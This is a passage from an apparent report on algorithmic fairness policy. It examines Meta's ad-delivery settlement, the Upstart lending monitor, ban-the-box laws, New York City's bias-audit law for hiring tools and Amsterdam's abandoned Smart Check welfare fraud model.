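Coverage counts ads without regard to their size, so Meta could also meet a coverage target by keeping small campaigns within the limits and letting large ones exceed them. To see how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues used public data on nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit. The largest 19% account for 1.03 billion impressions, or 79% of the total, whereas a random 19% would account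 for about 250 million.

This calculation shows what the terms would permit if housing ads vary in size as political ads do. There is no evidence that Meta picks ads this way. Guidehouse found slightly higher coverage among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300 (85.5% versus 83.8% for race at the 10% limit). That is mildly reassuring, but an ad with 2,000 impressions is still tiny. The reviewer could settle the question by publishing coverage separately for the largest campaigns.

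Measuring race and gender separately leaves another gap. If an ad goes half to White women and half to Black men in an evenly mixed audience, its variance is zero on both traits, although no Black woman has seen it. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for lawyers and enforcement agencies, that the VRS does not protect against discrimination based on such combinations of traits. The VRS also leaves out traits such as disability and national origin. Ebadolahi proposes minimum standards for future agreements, including equal reach, coverage of large campaigns and a ban on levelling down.

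### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested a simpler way of evening out delivery to see whether the settlement's aim necessarily reduced reach. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS.

In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Advertisers would also find this method much easier to understand. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers offer the method as a sign that better designs exist, not as a finished solution.

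Most advertisers could not split their budgets by race and gender themselves, because they rarely know the race of their audience and Meta does not let them choose a gender for housing ads. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. But Meta would then be openly assigning money by race and gender, whereas its present software never receives an individual's race. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the present, opaque system, even if it reaches fewer people.

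### Meta's answer and the limits of the audit

Meta can fairly reply that it met the terms the government negotiated. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) says that Meta developed the VRS over a year of work with the Justice Department, and a later addition to the post reports that the outside reviewer had verified compliance a second time. The company had no duty to maximise reach, and it chose to extend the system beyond housing.

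Meta's more general defence is that its software shows people the ads most likely to interest them. The Intercept (2024) quotes Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist who worked on the audit, rejecting this explanation because nobody can disprove it. An outsider cannot tell whether the system has found a person's real preference or is repeating a pattern in old data. The defence is also weaker for housing than for shoes, because someone who has never clicked on an ad for a flat in a certain district may still want to live there.

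The researchers could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran under the VRS. This weakens the audit, because ads compared with their own average were bound to look fairly close to the target. However, in a separate check, the audience that Meta matched to real accounts was about 43% Black, close to the 42% the researchers had used, which supports their estimate.

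The two versions of each ad also ran on different audiences, to stop them competing with each other, so they may have faced different competing ads. The experiment measured the effect of declaring an ad as housing, which could change more than the VRS. Results from small one-day campaigns in one state may not hold for a national campaign for real homes. These choices probably don't explain the large and consistent change in the race tests, but the exact size of the fall in reach is less certain.

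### After the settlement

The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. By then the public record had been thin for some time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* lists five reviewer reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. In January 2026, the page was still dated January 2025. Federal agencies had meanwhile retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

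Meta still bars advertisers from selecting a gender or using lookalike audiences for housing, job and financial ads, according to *Special Ad Categories*, its guide for advertisers updated in May 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to company policies, shows that Meta's help page still gave housing ads special treatment in September. These rules concern targeting. The guide does not mention the VRS, so it doesn't show whether the system still adjusts delivery.

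An ordinary advertiser could check this, because the audit needed no special access. Repeating the hair-product test on three audiences would take six ads at $20 each.

### How much accuracy a fairer loan model may lose

The Meta settlement set a numerical target and left open how to reach it, but the rule at issue in a dispute over the online lender Upstart had no such target. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group can defend it as serving a legitimate business need. The defence can fail if a different model with a smaller gap between groups, called a less discriminatory alternative, would also serve that need. The law does not specify how accurate the alternative has to be.

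Upstart runs a lending platform for partner banks and uses information that older credit scores leave out, including education. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the terms offered to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

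Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than White applicants. It also searched for alternative models that would narrow the gap and found candidates, but the final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over whether they were accurate enough for Upstart to adopt.

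The monitor proposed treating two models as comparably accurate when the difference in their accuracy was within statistical uncertainty. Upstart objected that small differences matter to a lender even when a single test cannot establish them with confidence.

Suppose the current model is expected to lose $5 million to defaults on $100 million of loans, and an alternative that approves more Black applicants is expected to lose $5.05 million. The margin of error on the difference is $100,000. The monitor would conclude that the alternative has not been shown to be worse, so the lender has no business need for the more discriminatory model. Upstart would argue that $50,000 is still the best estimate of the extra loss. A company that improves its model through many small updates could also lose a lot of accuracy if it accepted a loss of this size each time.

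Both arguments have some force. The monitor's test is odd because its result depends on how much data the lender has. With four times as many loans, the margin of error would fall to about $50,000, and with even more, the same alternative would fail. But if a lender may reject any alternative with a slightly higher expected loss, the doctrine only requires it to correct its own mistakes. A regulator could avoid both problems by treating the dispute as a decision about who should pay for fairness rather than a statistical question, and stating in advance how much extra loss a lender must accept for a given reduction in the gap.

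Upstart could also point to its model's advantage over older methods. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported results from the company's own tests, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. More accurate prediction can therefore both widen access and raise profits. The monitor's question, however, concerned the choice between two modern models.

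### Hiding criminal records from employers

Ban-the-box laws keep criminal records out of the first stage of hiring. The name refers to the box on application forms that people with a record have to tick. Arif Khan and colleagues describe the policy as a powerful way to ensure that people with a record aren't rejected without consideration. Many supporters also hoped it would help Black men, who are more likely than White men to have a record.

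An employer that can't ask about criminal records but wants to avoid people who have them can guess based on race. Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants and 15 of 100 White applicants have records, and the employer interviews only people it thinks have less than a 20% chance of having one. If it can ask, it interviews the 70 Black and 85 White applicants without records. If the law forbids asking, it applies each group's average to everyone in the group, so it interviews all the White applicants and none of the Black applicants. The law therefore gains interviews for 15 White applicants with records, while 70 Black applicants without records lose theirs.

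Real employers are less mechanical, but Agan and Starr found a milder version of this pattern in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a criminal record and used names that suggested his race. Among employers that asked about records, applicants without one received 63% more callbacks, so the question had been a serious barrier for those with one. At companies that had to remove the question, White applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar Black applicants rose from 7% to 43%.

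Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. The recruiters modelled by Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess do the same when software hides facts that would have corrected their beliefs.

A callback does not always lead to a job, and the evidence on employment is much less settled. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) compares places that adopted these laws at different times, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. It finds that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

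Burton and Wasser question how reliable that estimate is. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, they corrected errors in the coding of the laws and found that the result from the monthly survey hardly changed, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, no longer showed a detectable effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-box laws: Fair and effective?*, added later years, when the laws spread quickly, and found no systematic link between the laws and employment among less-educated men of any racial group.

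The laws may not have helped people with records much either. Rose (2021) linked conviction and employment records in Seattle and found that the city's law had a negligible effect on former offenders' employment and earnings. Employers may have just checked records later. But in the public sector, Craigie (2020) found that people with convictions became more likely to get jobs and young minority men did not become less likely to.

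These findings can be reconciled, because Agan and Starr studied private firms, while many of the laws cover only public employers, which may have more reason to pursue the policy's aim. A man who misses a callback from one firm may also find work at another. The experiment is still strong evidence that private employers who can't see applicants' criminal records can guess at them from race. The evidence that ban-the-box laws lowered Black men's employment across the country is considerably weaker.

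### Investors who narrowed a gap for profit

In each of these cases, somebody asked a firm to do something it would not otherwise have done. By contrast, Lindsey Raymond's *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (2025) describes a racial gap that narrowed because investors wanted to make money.

Raymond studied the American market for single-family houses. Investors who value houses by algorithm need digital property records, and local governments digitized their records at different times, so Raymond could compare places before and after algorithms became practical. After digitization, algorithmic investors entered the market and bought mainly from minority owners, whose houses had been selling for less than comparable ones. The average price of minority-owned homes rose by 5%, and the racial gap in house prices shrank by 45%.

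Suppose two houses are each worth $200,000 to an investor, but human buyers pay only $180,000 for the one with a Black owner. An investor who looks at the house's characteristics and ignores the owner can offer $190,000 and still expect a profit. Other buyers then have to raise their offers to compete. Raymond found that most of the narrowing in the price gap came from owner-occupiers and investors relying on human judgement paying more in response.

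The result is good evidence that profit does not always work against fairness, and it fits what the economic theory of prejudice predicts. But the gain went to homeowners who sold. Families hoping to buy in the same neighbourhoods, many of them also from minorities, faced higher prices and more competition from investors. A narrower gap in sale prices therefore does not show that minority households as a whole became better off.

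### When the firm's interest and the aim coincide

The housing investors profited from other people's mistakes, and the maker of the health algorithm could gain by correcting its own. When mistakes like these cause a gap, a regulator may achieve a lot by making data available or letting competitors enter the market.

The easy gains had already been made when Upstart's dispute began. The company still had to decide whether to accept a small expected loss in return for a smaller gap, which better prediction could not settle. The private employers in Agan and Starr's experiment wanted to avoid people with criminal records both before and after the law hid those records from them. The law did not change that motive, and it removed the information that had protected Black applicants without a record.

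Meta does not obviously profit from showing housing ads to White people rather than Black people, so it had no strong reason to resist the settlement's aim. But it also did not bear the cost of achieving that aim inefficiently. A firm can therefore have a conflict of interest when others pay for compliance, even if it does not object to the result.

Rewriting a rule can change firms' incentives. If the settlement had required equal reach without a fall in total reach, Meta would have failed to comply whenever the VRS reduced the number of people reached, and its engineers would have had more reason to split budgets. If it had also required Meta to absorb the extra cost, the company would have had a financial reason to find the cheapest method. A ban-the-box law could likewise require large employers to report callbacks by race, so that guessing at applicants' criminal records based on race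 would show up in the figures.

Stricter wording might lead Meta to charge more for housing ads or stop accepting some of them, and it might lead a lender that must tolerate higher losses to stop making small loans. The people who drafted the Meta settlement could reasonably have feared that the company would refuse tougher terms and fight the case in court. The formula they secured was achievable, and Meta's engineers met it.

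## Do audit and disclosure duties change what deployers do?

Meta had to meet numerical targets and answer to a court. Many laws only require a deployer to test its system and publish the results by group, leaving other people to press it to change. Applicants might avoid employers with bad figures, employers might ask vendors for better software, and lawyers might sue over the worst cases. With this approach, legislators don't have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

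On the technical view, employers that see a gap will fix it, so published results should improve each year. If incentives decide the result, employers will publish flattering results and look for reasons to withhold the others. Researchers who study organisations would expect the audit to become a routine and recruiters to work much as before. Those who take the political view would look at who shaped the law's definitions and how much the government spends on enforcing it.

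The main test so far is New York City's law on hiring software, the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What New York requires

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) in November of that year, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

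The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Some of its results are:

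| Comparison | Group | Share above the median score | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Both | Hispanic or Latino men | 75% | 1.00 |
| Both | Asian women | 25% | 0.33 |

The women's ratio is just above 0.8, the level below which US guidelines see a sign of adverse impact. The ratio for Asian women is far below it. Meta's settlement doesn't cover such combinations of traits, so New York's rules are stricter in this respect. But the example includes only 12 Asian women. Three of them scored above the median, and a fourth doing so would have raised their ratio to 0.44.

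The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with these figures could post them and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### How an employer can be outside the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

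Suppose two employers lease the same scoring software. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 50% of the weight, more than a recruiter's reading of the CV (30%) or a skills test (20%). The second doesn't need one because it gives the score 40% and the recruiter 60%. Applicants cannot see these weights.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lara Groves and others showing that industry lobbying helped shape this definition and keep traits such as age and disability out of the audits. This supports the political view, because before any auditor started work, companies had already influenced who would have to comply.

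Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

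The 95% of employers with no visible audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software carries too little weight to count. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, sent notices only by email or post, or commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Only some of these explanations involve breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which one applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

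The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and call centres, where employers use these tools most.

The students' experience also casts doubt on whether applicants will supply the pressure. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. None of the published reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

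### Whether employers publish only good results

The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Selective publication could produce such a contrast. Suppose 50 employers have good audit results and 50 have poor ones. If 20 of the first group publish their audits and only four of the second do, 83% of the published audits will show good results.

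Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, that complicates this explanation. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because a full audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Even so, many employers published figures that a cautious lawyer would have preferred to keep private, so the simplest version of the incentive view, in which employers hide every poor result, is wrong.

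The technical view's prediction that results will improve is still untested. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier audit, and some employers or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

### Why silence can be cheaper than publishing

An imaginary employer has already paid for an audit and is deciding whether to publish it. A discrimination lawsuit would cost the employer $2 million. The chance of one in the next year is 1% if it doesn't publish, 1.05% if it publishes a good result and 5% if it publishes a poor one. If it doesn't publish, the city has a 2% chance of catching it and imposing $100,000 in penalties.

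| | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish: expected cost of lawsuits | $21,000 | $100,000 |
| Stay silent: expected cost of lawsuits | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Stay silent: expected penalties | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Publish, by $1,000 | Stay silent, by $78,000 |

With penalties of $100,000, an employer with a poor result would save money by publishing only if the chance of detection exceeded 80%. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. At that level, a detection rate of about 15% would be enough.

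If everyone knew which employers the law covered, applicants and lawyers would suspect a bad result when a covered employer published no audit results, so staying silent would protect it less. Under null compliance, a silent employer may not use the software at all, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result.

An employer can also avoid the choice by never commissioning an audit, so it has no damaging figures to disclose. Or it can stop using the tool. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such systems elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This changes what deployers do, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software treat them better than the software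 did.

The risk of a lawsuit also depends on politics. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes the Trump administration's attack on disparate-impact protections. When employers are less likely to be sued, they can publish a poor audit result more safely, but they also have less reason to improve it. New York may be moving the other way. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer whose AI tool has a discriminatory impact may be liable unless the employer has the kind of business-need defence at issue in the Upstart dispute.

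### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. It found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

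The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department had not consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies on the list had already published something, so even a perfect review would have missed the employers that stayed silent, which are the ones with the most to hide. Finding them requires asking employers that have posted nothing whether they use such tools. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

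The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations beyond complaints, to study why so few people complained, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt report this reply for DCI Consulting. The firm sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

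The department's leadership has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, spent his first ten months as commissioner pursuing a more aggressive approach. He has more money and staff, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

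More staff should raise the chance of detection. But in the imaginary example, raising that chance from 2% to 10% would add only $8,000 to the expected cost of not publishing, so the employer with a poor result would still withhold it. The new leadership would have more effect by combining investigations with penalties near the legal maximum.

### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor sees

The rules bar people from auditing a tool they helped develop or use. Auditors also cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or hold a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, much as Meta paid its outside reviewer. An auditor known for harsh reports may have trouble finding clients.

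Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool in any respect. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may have withheld the reports. Leniency would be less likely if an agency assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, and compulsory filing would stop clients from withholding reports.

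Auditors also can't normally inspect the vendor's model or training data, because the employers who hire them usually lease the software and can't inspect these either. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also combine records from several employers, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they are reading.

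Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left them out. Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women it selected, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63% and the ratio about 1.27.

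Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The true share is probably much smaller, since these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

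The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Bias audits omitted this check before the law existed. Narayanan bases his point about vendors that advertise their bias audits on a 2020 study by Manish Raghavan and colleagues. More generally, a Stanford study of hiring tools found that a system can pass an audit without being fair, according to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

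### What audits can still do

An impact ratio is easy to calculate once an employer has the records, because it needs only two counts for each group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to automate the work, but they also criticise the law's data requirements and metrics. Without an audit, a rejected applicant has no way to learn that the tool rejected most applicants from her group.

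An audit that measures only selection rates can also help a claimant challenge a tool that doesn't work. If the employer defends a published gap in court as a business necessity, it has to show that the tool is related to the job, which the audit doesn't test. But the prospect of such a challenge also makes publication expensive for employers.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers stop and discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. The employers that withdrew tools from New York are some evidence of this. An organisational researcher would also hope for this effect, since it changes how a company makes decisions even if no applicant reads the report.

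A few changes would make it easier to tell what it means when an employer posts no audit. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose, such as ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want a central public collection of audits, as do Gerchick and colleagues. The city could go further and require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. A false statement would be a clear breach, and the city could check a random sample.

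Wright and colleagues also want employers to report on the alternative to the software. If a tool's ratio for Black applicants is 0.85 and the company's recruiters would have produced a ratio of 0.7, a Black applicant who avoids the tool may be making a mistake.

Employers could instead file detailed records confidentially with the regulator. This would reduce the legal risk employers face when they measure honestly, and it would give investigators better data than a public summary. But applicants and their lawyers would not see the figures, so it would work only with a more active regulator than the one the Comptroller described.

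A legislature could also protect employers that publish a poor result and search for a less discriminatory alternative. In the imaginary example, suppose this protection lowers the chance of a lawsuit after a poor result from 5% to 2%. Publishing would then cost $40,000, still more than the $22,000 cost of silence. If the city also raised the chance of detection to 25%, silence would cost $45,000 and the employer would publish, though the higher chance of detection would not be enough without the legal protection.

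Such protection would make lawsuits harder for applicants whom the tool has already harmed. A time limit on the protection would reduce this problem. The legislature could also withdraw the protection from any employer that finds a workable alternative but keeps using the old tool.

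## Can a fairness intervention last without political support?

The text of New York's law on hiring software stayed the same, but how vigorously the city enforced it depended on who ran the department in charge. A fairness standard that a deployer sets for itself also needs continued support from somebody in power. Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair algorithm for its welfare office, but the politician responsible ended the project after a few months of live use.

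### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

Dutch welfare inspectors were known for being intrusive long before they used algorithms. In 1984 a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office secretly recorded a male friend's visits to Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three. The office cut her benefits, and she had to go to court to get them back. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every applicant, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations.

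Software for detecting benefits fraud then made things worse. Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

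The city began designing a replacement, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

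The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of debt collection as the main goal, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. Catching errors early would serve both goals. The project cost roughly €500,000 by the city's estimate, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

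The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features. These covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score.

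Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor sample of the people it would judge. Investigators had found a problem in more than half of those cases, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its own tests. The city also admitted that staff had to use their judgement to decide which applications to investigate, so the model could learn their habits as well as the facts.

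### How the city defined a fair share of mistakes

Amsterdam wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants in each group for investigation. It calculated this share out of all applicants in the group, whereas error-rate balance counts only those who had done nothing wrong. The table gives both measures, and two others, for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
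|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. In the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

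The city's metric can hide a large difference between groups in honest applicants' risk of wrongful investigation. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and the model wrongly flags ten people in each, so the metric is 10% for both. If 50 people in the first group and only 25 in the second filled in their forms correctly, an honest applicant's risk is 20% in the first group and 40% in the second.

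City officials had considered the measure in the last row and rejected it as too concerned with efficiency. They gave priority to the distress that a baseless investigation causes. That reason is defensible, but it also supports counting honest applicants separately, which their chosen metric does not do.

### From the first model to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on past applications, where its scores could not affect anyone. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The team also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do before they automate. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

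To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, counting some past cases more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. A programmer can count each problem case as 1.25 cases if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not, and swap those weights for cases without problems. Each group then has the equivalent of 50 problem cases and 50 clean ones, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

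On the test data, the reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. The team had not tried to correct other gaps. The difference between men and women remained, and the difference in error rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat people with particular combinations of characteristics unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

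In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted it. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

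The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance conflicts with this. It is more detailed, but it relies on totals that the city calculated for them, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

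The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, or 120 people. At a rate 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 13 such pilots. The city therefore had a worrying result but could not be sure whether the model discriminated.

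In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council accepted his decision in April 2024.

### The people who had objected from the start

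In late 2021, Amsterdam city staff presented the plan to a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In response, the team used fewer variables and removed age, which council members considered discriminatory. But the council had objected to the project as a whole, and it could only advise. Elected city councillors had little more say. They learned of the pilot in the month the city had planned to start it, after years of development.

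Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said every member had opposed the system. She and other advocates wanted the city to address burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants, and benefits that lagged behind living costs. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, which is close to the kind of use Green recommends.

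In January 2024, two months after the alderman's decision, the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) gives the formal explanation that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check. The city promised a new system of representation and would consult organisations that represent recipients in the meantime.

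### Why Smart Check failed

Much of the failure has a technical explanation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off score was too low for real applicants, who had far fewer serious errors than the people in the training data. The team could have raised the cut-off to reduce the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain and fix. It may have been partly chance, or applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data. In either case, a correction that worked on old records was not enough, which is evidence against the more confident claims made for technical design.

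The city's incentives explain little about the model's errors. It wanted a fair system, published its methods and had no obvious reason to prefer one group to another, so the case is a counterexample to the idea that deployers fail at fairness because they don't want it. Incentives do help explain the decision to stop. A politician who approves a biased algorithm after the childcare scandal can expect personal blame, whereas nobody had blamed him for the habits of individual caseworkers. Bail judges in Kentucky seem to have responded to blame in a similar way.

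Researchers who study organisations would look at where the training labels came from. Caseworkers had chosen which applicants to investigate, and investigators had decided what counted as a serious problem, so the model was trained on the judgments of the office it was meant to improve. Smart Check also left the investigators' powers unchanged, so an applicant it wrongly flagged would still face the same requests and payment delays.

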